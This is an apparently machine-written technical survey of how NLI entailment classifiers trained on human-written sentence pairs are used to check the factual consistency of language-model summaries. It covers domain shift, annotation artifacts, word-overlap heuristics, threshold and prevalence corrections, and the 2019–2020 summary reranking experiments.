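# Domain shift from human-written to machine-generated text in entailment-based evaluators

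## How entailment classifiers are used to check machine-generated text

Language models write summaries, answers and reports from source documents, and some of what they write has no support in the source. To measure how often this happens, many people who build or compare these models use automatic checks, because reading every output against its source is slow. A common check uses an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It tests for factual consistency, which means that the source supports every claim in the generated text, whether or not those claims are true.

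Most entailment classifiers were trained on sentence pairs written by people. When they score a language model's output, the text differs from their training data. This difference, called domain shift, can make the scores less accurate. It is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from machine authorship, because several other things usually change along with the author.

### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

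The classifier's task is natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment. It judges one text, the hypothesis, against another that is taken as given, the premise. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the labels to their annotators using the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise. The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since it may be true but the caption mentions neither puppies nor a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because dogs cannot run and sit at once.

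Entailment in this sense is looser than logical proof. The guidelines for the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a shared task run by the US standards institute NIST, give the usual definition, in which a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The definition assumes that the reader has ordinary background knowledge.

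### How people wrote the training pairs

Three datasets supply much of the training data for these classifiers. For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues showed photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 crowdworkers. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, balanced across the three labels because every prompt called for one of each. The sentences are short, with premises averaging 14.1 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and hypotheses 8.3.

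In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) kept the procedure but replaced the captions with sentences from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, again with equal classes, and its premises average 22.3 words. Only five of the genres appear in the training portion, and the other five test a classifier on unfamiliar material.

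For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a current classifier would mislabel. The writer saw the classifier's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other people then checked the successful attempts. Three rounds, each against a stronger classifier, produced 162,865 training pairs. The passages are several sentences long (250 to 600 characters in the first round), but only about 5% of the hypotheses are longer than twenty words. The training labels are less balanced than in the older datasets (32% entailment, 42% neutral and 26% contradiction), while the test labels are balanced.

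In all three datasets, a person wrote a sentence to fit a preassigned label. This left shortcut cues (surface features that predict the label without being the reason for it) in the wording.

### From classifier to consistency checker

Turning an entailment classifier into a consistency checker requires no further training. The source document D goes in as the premise and the generated text G as the hypothesis. The classifier returns three probabilities that add up to one, and the checker keeps the probability of entailment:

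score(D, G) = P(entailment | premise = D, hypothesis = G)

The text counts as consistent if its entailment score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a source reports that a council approved its budget on Tuesday, and a summary adds that the vote was unanimous. The classifier might return 0.30 for entailment, 0.65 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, so the summary would fail at a threshold of 0.5.

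In an early use of this approach, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used a classifier trained on MultiNLI to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles against the articles. The researchers noted that the classifier was not ideal for the job because MultiNLI pairs single sentences with single sentences. Its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for the best of the common word-overlap measures. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency metrics on 11 datasets, also compared whole texts, using a much larger model trained on ANLI. Other systems split the texts into sentences first and combine the scores.

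The method is still in use. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes it with retrieved evidence as the premise and single claims from the output as hypotheses. NLI classifiers are also used in detectors that have no source document and instead sample several answers from the same model. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) audits two of these detectors. SelfCheckGPT-NLI measures the share of sampled answers that contradict the main answer. Semantic entropy groups samples that entail one another and measures how widely the samples are spread across the groups. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims, using the off-the-shelf classifier deberta-large-mnli. When such a detector compares one sampled answer with another, a language model wrote both the premise and the hypothesis, so the shift from human to machine authorship affects both.

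Some evaluations use one fixed score threshold, while others tune it for each dataset. Vectara runs a public leaderboard that scores each summary from 0 to 1 with the company's own detection model, HHEM, and counts any score under 0.5 as a hallucination. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the leaderboard covers more than 130 language models. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) picked a separate threshold for each of their six datasets, using labelled examples set aside for the purpose. Tuning in this way can correct for a general rise or fall in scores on new text, which a fixed threshold cannot do. However, people checking a new model's output often have no labelled examples to tune on.

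### Why neutral counts as an error

In NLI, neutral is an ordinary label, and a third of SNLI hypotheses are neutral by design. In consistency checking, it usually means that the generator added something. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) match intrinsic errors to contradiction and extrinsic errors to neutral. Their example is a news report of a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the city of Lucca. The summary places the earthquake in central Italy and says it killed at least seven people and injured more than 100. The wrong location is an intrinsic error. They class the casualties as extrinsic because the source does not report them. The distinction is not always clear, though. The source mentions "no immediate reports of injuries or damage", so another annotator might well call the casualties a contradiction.

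A checker that detected only contradictions would miss most errors. In the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, between 63% and 72% of each system's outputs contained extrinsic material, while 17% to 20% contained intrinsic errors. More than 90% of the extrinsic material was false. Merging neutral with contradiction loses little accuracy in practice. When Laban and colleagues gave their checker all three probabilities instead of entailment alone, its accuracy changed by half a point at most.

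Researchers disagree about whether added material is always a fault. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is true. For example, one of their systems correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year that the article never gave. *TRUE* is stricter and counts a text as consistent only if its source supports it, even if the text is true. One reason the paper gives is that judgements of truth depend on what the judge knows and believes.

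The strict definition bars a checker from using background knowledge, which NLI annotators may use, so the two tasks differ even when the text is human-written. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting them, while its summary contains the phrase "President Obama". Many NLI annotators would probably accept that as entailed, but Maynez and colleagues count it as an intrinsic error.

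### Two measures of accuracy

Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. In the six datasets of Laban and colleagues, the share of consistent summaries runs from 6.6% to 90.6%, and on the last of these a checker that approved everything would be right nine times in ten. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent texts and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

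balanced accuracy = ½ × (consistent texts passed ÷ all consistent texts + inconsistent texts flagged ÷ all inconsistent texts)

A test set might contain 90 consistent summaries and 10 inconsistent ones. A checker that passes 81 of the consistent summaries and flags 6 of the inconsistent ones has a plain accuracy of 87%. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries (90%) and on inconsistent ones (60%). A checker that passes all 100 has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as chance.

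ROC-AUC, the main measure in *TRUE*, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Suppose three consistent texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent texts score 0.6 and 0.2. The consistent text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

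Domain shift can change balanced accuracy without changing ROC-AUC. If every score in that example fell by half, the order of the scores would stay the same, and so would the ROC-AUC. But with the threshold still at 0.5, the checker would reject all five texts, and its balanced accuracy would drop from 58% to 50%. Reporting only ROC-AUC can therefore hide a failure that matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold.

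### What changes when the classifier moves to model output

Five things tend to change together when a classifier leaves its training data and starts to score the output of language models.

- The author. In SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI a person wrote every hypothesis. In consistency checking a language model wrote it.
- The length. News articles in the summarisation sets of *TRUE* average several hundred tokens (548 in one, 359 in another), and the summaries in those two sets average 41 and 63. The gap is not inevitable. In BEGIN, a *TRUE* dataset of dialogue responses that models wrote, sources average 23 tokens and responses 14, which is close to the sentence pairs of NLI.
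- The genre. Photo captions and the ten genres of MultiNLI give way to news summaries, chat replies or answers drawn from a company's documents.
- The kinds of error. A crowdworker who must write a false sentence makes it false on purpose. A language model's errors are by-products of an attempt to do something else, and their mix differs from that in human text. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark the summaries that journalists had written for the same BBC articles, 7.4% contained intrinsic errors, less than half the rate of any of the four systems. Extrinsic material was about as common in the journalists' summaries (73%) as in the systems'.
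- The prevalence of errors, meaning the share of texts that their source does not support. About two thirds of NLI training pairs are not entailments. Among generated texts the share varies enormously. More than 70% of the machine-written BBC summaries contained unsupported material, while *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) found average rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for ten recent models on a data-analysis benchmark. Within a single study of small models, Cherif found that the rate differed 37-fold from one subject area to another.

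The prevalence of inconsistent texts affects how often a classifier's flags are correct, even when the classifier performs exactly as before. The checker with a balanced accuracy of 75% flagged 15 of its 100 summaries, and 6 of those flags were correct. If it checked 1,000 texts of which only 10 were inconsistent, at the same rates it would flag 6 of those 10 along with 99 consistent ones. Its balanced accuracy would still be 75%, but about 94% of its flags would be false alarms. A user could easily mistake this for a failure to cope with machine-written text.

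Accuracy can also drop sharply between human-written datasets. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a leading NLI model of the time, separately on SNLI and MultiNLI, which people had written under nearly the same instructions. ESIM labelled 86.7% of the SNLI test pairs correctly after training on SNLI, but only 60.7% after training on MultiNLI. A change of genre does not always cause a large loss, however. The MultiNLI-trained model was almost as accurate on the five genres absent from its training data (72.1%) as on the five included in it (72.3%). ESIM is an old model and the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones, but a 26-point gap between two human-written datasets still warrants caution.

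A drop in accuracy on model output is, by itself, weak evidence that machine authorship caused the drop. Huang and colleagues explained the poor performance of ready-made NLI models on summaries without mentioning who wrote the text. They pointed to domain shift, the models' reliance on word overlap and the length of the premise. The central question is how much of the drop comes from the change of author, and how much would remain if a person had written texts of the same length and genre, with the same errors at the same rate.

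## Why a classifier trained on human-written pairs can misjudge generated text

In consistency checking, the input to the classifier is a source document together with a generated text. Call this pair x, and call its label y, which is either "supported" or "unsupported". A labelled dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting a given pair with a given label. There are two ways to split this distribution:

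P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Domain shift means that the joint distribution of text pairs x and labels y differs between the training data and the texts that the classifier now scores. This distribution factors as either P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y). P(x) describes which kinds of pair occur, and P(y | x) describes the label that a particular pair deserves. P(y) is the prevalence of each label, and P(x | y) describes what supported and unsupported texts look like. The consequences of a shift depend on which of these parts has changed.

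### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photo captions may have to score a three-sentence summary of a news report. A careful reader would judge both by the same rule, so P(y | x) does not change. The classifier can still fail because it learned only an approximation of that rule, and its training did not ensure that the approximation would be accurate for pairs unlike those in the training data.

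In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers check the output of three summarisation systems on a sample of 100 news summaries. One system made errors in 8% of its summaries, the other two in 25% and 26%. If a checker is switched from the most accurate system to either of the others, the share of unsupported summaries in its input roughly triples. The two less accurate systems also rephrased more, so their unsupported summaries probably looked different too, which would mean this is not purely label shift.

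In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same pair should get a different label. NLI and consistency checking treat background knowledge differently, so the phrase "President Obama" can be entailed under one guideline and unsupported under the other. Counting neutral as a failure doesn't solve this problem, because the classifier may have learned to label such phrases as entailed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no method can handle arbitrary changes in how labels relate to inputs.

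Changing only the author of a sentence from a human to a machine is a covariate shift, because whether a source supports the sentence depends on the two texts, not on who wrote them. Concept shift comes from differences in annotation guidelines, and a researcher can remove it by applying the same guideline to human-written and machine-written text.

Real cases usually mix covariate shift and label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that neither alone is an adequate assumption for common adaptation tasks. The two are also hard to tell apart, and under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone is not enough to do it. Suppose a company switches to a new language model and the average entailment score of its summaries falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The new model may make more errors, or the classifier may give lower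 scores to its style of writing. Both explanations fit the scores, so somebody has to read and label a sample of the summaries to find out.

### A ceiling on the error

The best-known theoretical result on this problem limits how badly a classifier trained in one domain can do in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, write S for the training domain and T for the new one, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a classifier h in each. For every classifier h in a class H,

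ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A classifier's error on the new texts is at most the sum of its error in the training domain, half the divergence between the two sets of inputs, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains.

The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap, over any two classifiers in H, between how often they disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. If some two of them disagree on 5% of training pairs and 45% of summaries, half the divergence is at least 0.40. The term λ equals ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the classifier in H with the lowest total error across the two domains.

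The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on the new texts only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in T. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in S plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of the divergence. In S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

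New kinds of text can raise the divergence between the two domains. Concept shift, where the same pair needs a different label in each domain, raises λ, the combined error of the best shared classifier, because no single classifier can be right in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes that making two domains look alike cannot produce a low error when the best shared classifier is bad.

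However, the bound gives only a maximum error rate, not a prediction. If the training error is 10%, half the divergence is 0.40 and λ is 0.05, the maximum is 55%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Actual errors of 50%, 10% and 3% would all be consistent with that. The divergence also depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, which may be very different from the one in use.

Two of the bound's terms are also hard to obtain. Estimating λ takes labelled examples from the new domain, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone who had enough of them would not need to adapt a classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists the bound among those that contain a term nobody can estimate. Measuring the divergence from a finite sample adds a term for sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,600 features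 of Amazon reviews. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, the sampling-error term for those classifiers is nearly 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

They used the theory qualitatively instead. They trained a linear classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another, and used its success as a rough measure of the distance between the two types. They then trained sentiment classifiers on different product types and tested them on clothing reviews. The classifiers trained on more distant types made more errors, which supports the general warning that a large divergence is a reason to expect more errors.

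We could learn little about machine authorship from the same procedure. News summaries are several times as long as SNLI hypotheses, so a rule based on length alone would separate the two domains almost perfectly, even if journalists had written every summary. Even if the lengths were equal, a detector's ability to recognise machine-written text would not show that an entailment classifier misjudges it.

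### Cues in the hypothesis

Which texts a classifier gets wrong depends on the features it relies on, and the bound does not account for these. Even when covariate shift leaves the correct label of each pair unchanged, it can break the link between labels and a surface feature, causing errors in a classifier that relies on that feature. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) defines an evaluator as spuriously correlated with a feature if it agrees with human judgement on the usual data but, on a test set where the feature no longer correlates with human judgement, stops agreeing and still tracks the feature.

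A simple way to look for such features in NLI data is to train a classifier on the hypotheses without their premises, which is called the hypothesis-only test. Since entailment is a relation between two texts, this classifier should do no better than chance. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small on SNLI both ways. It reached 89.4% accuracy with the premises and 61.6% without them, compared with 33.3% for chance. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had already reached 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI from the hypotheses alone, with a much simpler model that uses only words and short word sequences.

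The cues come from habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. Denying something is an easy way to write a false sentence, and all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" in the SNLI training data are contradictions. The words "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment because replacing a specific word with a general one is an easy way to write a true sentence. Workers often produced neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the two-dogs example in the SNLI instructions, which uses "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue, since about 60% of entailed SNLI hypotheses have seven tokens or fewer, while half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more are neutral.

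Such cues can be missing from generated text or can mislead the classifier. Few news summaries mention sleeping cats, so a classifier that gained accuracy from such phrases loses that advantage. A summary that correctly reports that no one was hurt contains a phrase associated with contradiction in SNLI, so the classifier could wrongly label it a contradiction. A classifier that had learned to associate length with neutrality would tend to give long summaries low entailment scores, whoever wrote them.

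It is less certain how far modern classifiers depend on these cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only model had labelled each pair correctly. ESIM, which received both texts, scored 92.6% on the pairs that model got right and 71.3% on the rest, but the rest may be harder for other reasons too. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested models trained on complete MultiNLI pairs with the premises removed. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which use the same transformer design as later language models, scored between 35% and 36%, about the same as always guessing the most common label. An older type of network reached 45%.

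These results do not conflict. The hypothesis-only test shows that the data contain enough cues to reach about 60%, but a model trained on both texts need not rely on them. The stress test is not conclusive either, since a missing premise is a very odd input, and a cue might still change the prediction when the premise is present. Neither test settles whether pairs written by language models carry cues of similar strength.

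### Word overlap and stitched sentences

Cues can also depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, and a test that removes the premise would miss these. When crowdworkers write an entailed sentence, they often just delete words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of hypotheses with the other two labels. With the three labels equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailments. A classifier can do very well on them by assuming that a premise entails any sentence built from its words.

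McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested this word-overlap heuristic in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In the MultiNLI training data, they counted 2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. They then used sentence templates to build a test set, HANS, in which the heuristic gives the right answer for only half the pairs. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", though the words are identical. Four models trained on MultiNLI labelled nearly all the true entailments correctly but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailments, where chance was 50%. BERT scored 0% on sentences that swap subject and object.

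Summarisation systems can make the errors that this heuristic lets through. In one case from Falke and colleagues, a news sentence describes "the home which was built for" the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife, and says that it opened "for inspection just a day after his sudden passing". A system joined the two phrases into "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Every word comes from the source, in the original order, but the sentence is false because "for inspection" is attached to the wrong verb. All five NLI models in the study gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%. A correct sentence, that the home was built for the Frasers, got 99% from BERT but only 34% from InferSent. Four of the five models scored the false sentence higher than the correct one.

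Word overlap explains why the false sentence scored so high, but not why the correct sentence, which also uses only words from the source, received low scores. Falke and colleagues suggest that the move from NLI data to news text is a further cause. A hurried editor could produce the same stitched sentence, so the relevant difference from the training data is the type of error, not machine authorship. Crowdworkers who set out to write something untrue almost never did it by rearranging the premise, so the classifiers were trained on few examples of this mistake.

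Reliance on copying also appears in evaluators built for summaries. Durmus and colleagues examined two of them, FactCC and DAE, on the output of 16 summarisation systems. They measured copying by density, the average length of the passages that a summary takes from its article. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness, and DAE's at 0.76 and 0.38. In comparisons of which of two systems was more faithful, both evaluators matched human judgments about 80% of the time, and so did density alone. Among systems that were faithful but copied little, all three fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. Neither evaluator was trained only on ordinary NLI pairs, so the problem is not confined to that kind of training.

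In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended a random sentence from the source to summaries that contained an error. The scores of most evaluators rose, often by as much as when a person had corrected the error. These evaluators included SummaC-Conv, the NLI-based checker that Laban and colleagues developed. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the amount of copied text and left the error in place.

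### When scores move and when their order changes

Domain shift can change scores in ways that need different remedies. Suppose a classifier gives two supported texts scores of 0.9 and 0.8, gives two unsupported texts 0.4 and 0.3, and passes any text that scores at least 0.5. The table compares these scores with three possible outcomes on generated text.

| Case | Supported texts | Unsupported texts | ROC-AUC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 |
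|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pairs | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.30 | 1 | 100% |
| All scores halve | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.15 | 1 | 50% |
| All scores move halfway to 1 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.65 | 1 | 50% |
| One unsupported text rises to 0.95 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.5 | 75% |

Halving every score preserves their order but makes the classifier reject everything, so balanced accuracy falls to 50% and all the mistakes are false alarms. Lowering the threshold to anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40 would restore perfect accuracy. When the scores rise instead, the classifier passes everything. Balanced accuracy is again 50%, but the mistakes are now missed errors, and the threshold has to be raised.

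The last row shows the stitched sentence. One unsupported text now scores higher than both supported ones, and no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 75%. At the old threshold, this looks like the mildest of the three failures, but it is the only one that changing the threshold cannot fix.

### When the detection rate falls

An unnoticed loss of accuracy also distorts estimates of a language model's error rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsupported texts and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones on human-written pairs. It then checks 1,000 model outputs, of which 100 are unsupported. If its accuracy carried over, it would flag 90 unsupported outputs and 90 supported ones, so it would flag 18% of all outputs and be right about half of those.

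Now suppose the classifier catches only 70% of errors in model output, with the same rate of false alarms. It flags 70 unsupported and 90 supported texts, or 16% of the total, and 44% of the flags are right. Neither percentage looks alarming, even though missed errors have tripled from 10 to 30. Someone who watched only the flag rate might even conclude that the language model had improved.

There is a standard correction for a detector's known mistakes. The flag rate is the sum of the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises:

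flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for evaluations in which one language model grades another. The formula is equally valid for an entailment classifier that passes or flags each text. In the example, the old detection rate of 90% gives (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 7.5%. The new rate of 70% gives 0.06 ÷ 0.60, which is the true 10%.

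The formula works well under label shift. If only 20 of the 1,000 texts were unsupported and the detector performed as it had on human-written pairs, it would flag 18 of them along with 98 supported texts, and the corrected estimate would be exactly 2%. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate remains unbiased when prevalence changes, provided that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Covariate shift can break that condition by changing both rates.

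Evidence from language-model judges suggests that these rates can differ considerably even between two generators. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two smaller models. The formula's denominator, detection rate minus false-alarm rate, was 0.094 for one model's answers and 0.382 for the other's. A small denominator magnifies any error in the rates. In the biology tests, reusing one model's rates for the other could reverse the comparison, making the better model appear worse. On mathematics questions, the same judge's values were closer, at 0.397 and 0.516. Machine-written text is therefore not necessarily one domain, and rates measured on one generator may not hold for another.

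In one dataset from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, the judge flagged no errors. No adjustment to a flag rate of zero can recover the true number of errors.

### Predictions

These mechanisms would leave different traces in data from generated text.

| Mechanism | What to expect | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift alone | Flags become more or less reliable, while balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC stay the same | The prevalence correction with the old rates |
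| A general rise or fall in scores | ROC-AUC holds, but balanced accuracy drops at the old threshold | A new threshold |
| Reliance on word overlap | The classifier misses errors made from source wording and flags supported paraphrases | Training examples in which overlap misleads |
| Cues in the hypothesis | Scores change with negation or length when the support does not | Training data that balance these features across labels |
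| Concept shift | Disagreements cluster where the guidelines differ, for instance over background knowledge, in human-written text too | Labels that follow the new guideline |
| Machine authorship itself | A gap remains between human and machine texts of the same length and genre, with the same errors at the same rate | Training on machine-written text |

Moving from human-written to generated text does not necessarily lower a classifier's scores or accuracy. If one classifier in the hypothesis class H labels both domains perfectly, the theory of Ben-David and colleagues allows the error of any other classifier in H to rise or fall by up to half the divergence between the domains. Error could fall if the classifier relies on the word-overlap heuristic. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested were almost perfect wherever that heuristic gave the right answer. If a generator copies closely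 when it is faithful and uses new words when it invents something, such a classifier would make fewer errors on its text than on accurate human paraphrases.

A classifier that relies on word overlap should give higher entailment scores to sentences that stay close to the source's wording, whether they are true or false. If a generator writes this way, more of its errors would pass a fixed threshold, and it could outrank a more accurate model that rephrases freely.

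## Tests of human-trained entailment models on annotated summaries

Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups tested entailment classifiers trained on human-written pairs by comparing their scores for model-written summaries with human labels. The first results were poor. Later results were much better, sometimes on the same summaries, and researchers gave different explanations for the early failures.

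### Reranking summaries in 2019

Falke and colleagues wanted to reduce the errors in summaries as well as detect them. A summarisation system usually works by beam search, which means that it keeps a number of candidate texts as it writes and outputs the most probable one. If a less probable candidate is free of errors, an entailment classifier might be able to find it. The researchers scored each candidate summary S, with sentences s₁ to sₙ, against the sentences d of the source document D:

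score(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max over d in D of N(d, sⱼ)

Here N(d, sⱼ) is the classifier's probability that d entails sⱼ. The formula takes the maximum over source sentences, because one is enough to support a summary sentence, and then the mean over summary sentences, because all of them need support. If the best source sentences for a two-sentence summary give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the summary scores 0.7. The candidate with the highest score becomes the new summary.

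The researchers used the summariser that had made errors in 26% of its summaries to produce five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Crowdworkers labelled every sentence, and a summary counted as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect. For 107 of the articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries, so the choice between them mattered. The summariser ranked an incorrect summary first for 42.1% of those 107 articles.

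The table gives the results when five NLI classifiers made the choice instead. Its last column shows results from a separate test on pairs of sentences. The NLI accuracies were measured on SNLI or MultiNLI, depending on each classifier's training data, so they are comparable only within each dataset.

| Ranked by | Trained on | NLI accuracy | Incorrect first choices | Misordered sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
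| Summariser's own order | – | – | 42.1% | – |
| Random order | – | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 86.4% | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| SSE | MultiNLI | 73.7% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.5% | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 70.3% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 83.6% | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | – | – | – | 16.1% |

The decomposable attention model, an early neural network for NLI, did no better than random choice. Only BERT helped substantially. It replaced 25 incorrect first choices with correct ones and 10 correct first choices with incorrect ones, which reduced the number of incorrect choices from 45 to 30. Higher accuracy on NLI did not reliably lead to better choices. SSE was more accurate than InferSent on MultiNLI, but it increased the number of incorrect summaries, while InferSent slightly reduced it.

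The researchers then tried reranking on 100 articles from the test portion of the dataset, this time choosing among all 100 candidates in the beam. They used ESIM because they did not yet have their BERT classifier during the manual checking. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. This is weak evidence that reranking with NLI can add errors, although Laban and colleagues later cited it as a sign of that. ESIM fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14, and if it had been equally likely to do either, a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in three. ESIM had also learned from photo captions, which are about as far from news as any NLI training data, and the result is little evidence of how BERT would perform.

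The last experiment removed most of the complications of reranking. From the labelled candidates, the researchers built 373 sets, each with one source sentence and two summary sentences about the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A classifier passed a set if it gave the correct sentence the higher entailment probability. The best of the five, ESIM, got the order wrong in 32.4% of cases, about twice as often as crowdworkers. Four of the five classifiers scored the sentence about the Frasers' home being "built for inspection" above its correct alternative. People can easily spot such errors, as in another summary from the study, "prince george is due to give birth to her second child", where the summariser had joined the wrong subject to the verb.

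Falke and colleagues suggested that these failures came from the change of genre from NLI data to news and from the classifiers' reliance on word overlap. They did not suggest machine authorship as a cause. Both summary sentences in each pair of their sentence-pair test came from the same summariser, so marking down all machine-written text by the same amount would not change their order. An unfamiliar style could cause misordering only by making the scores noisier or by favouring the false sentences.

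### Stronger classifiers on the same sentences

In 2020, three groups repeated the sentence-pair test with newer classifiers. Goyal and Durrett's *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* used the test as a baseline for its own evaluator. Barrantes and Herudek's *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* tested whether adding ANLI to the training data would help. Mishra, Patel and colleagues' *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* compared the sentence-pair test with a test on whole articles.

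| Classifier | Trained on | Tested by | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MultiNLI | Falke and colleagues | 64.1% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 71.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | Goyal and Durrett | 72.3% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | Goyal and Durrett | 78.3% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 78.6% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | Mishra and colleagues | 81.8% |
| ELECTRA | MultiNLI | Goyal and Durrett | 82.0% |
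| RoBERTa | MultiNLI and ANLI | Barrantes and Herudek | 82.6% |
| Crowdworkers | – | Falke and colleagues | 83.9% |

Every row used the same summary sentences, so their author, genre, length and errors did not vary. With NLI training pairs written entirely by people, better encoders (the pretrained networks under the classifiers) and harder training examples were enough to bring the score close to that of the crowdworkers. This suggests that machine authorship was not a serious obstacle to ranking these sentences.

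The individual figures are unreliable, though. With 373 pairs, the sampling error is four or five points in either direction. Barrantes and Herudek could not explain why their BERT classifier beat the 2019 one by seven points and presumed that the implementations differed. Goyal and Durrett tested their ELECTRA classifier at several stages of training and found that its accuracy on the summary pairs fluctuated while its accuracy on MultiNLI rose steadily. They concluded that general entailment is a fundamentally different problem from factual consistency. They also listed a mismatch between entailment training data and "model generations" among the weaknesses of NLI-based checkers. This comes close to attributing the problem to machine authorship, but they did not test that explanation separately.

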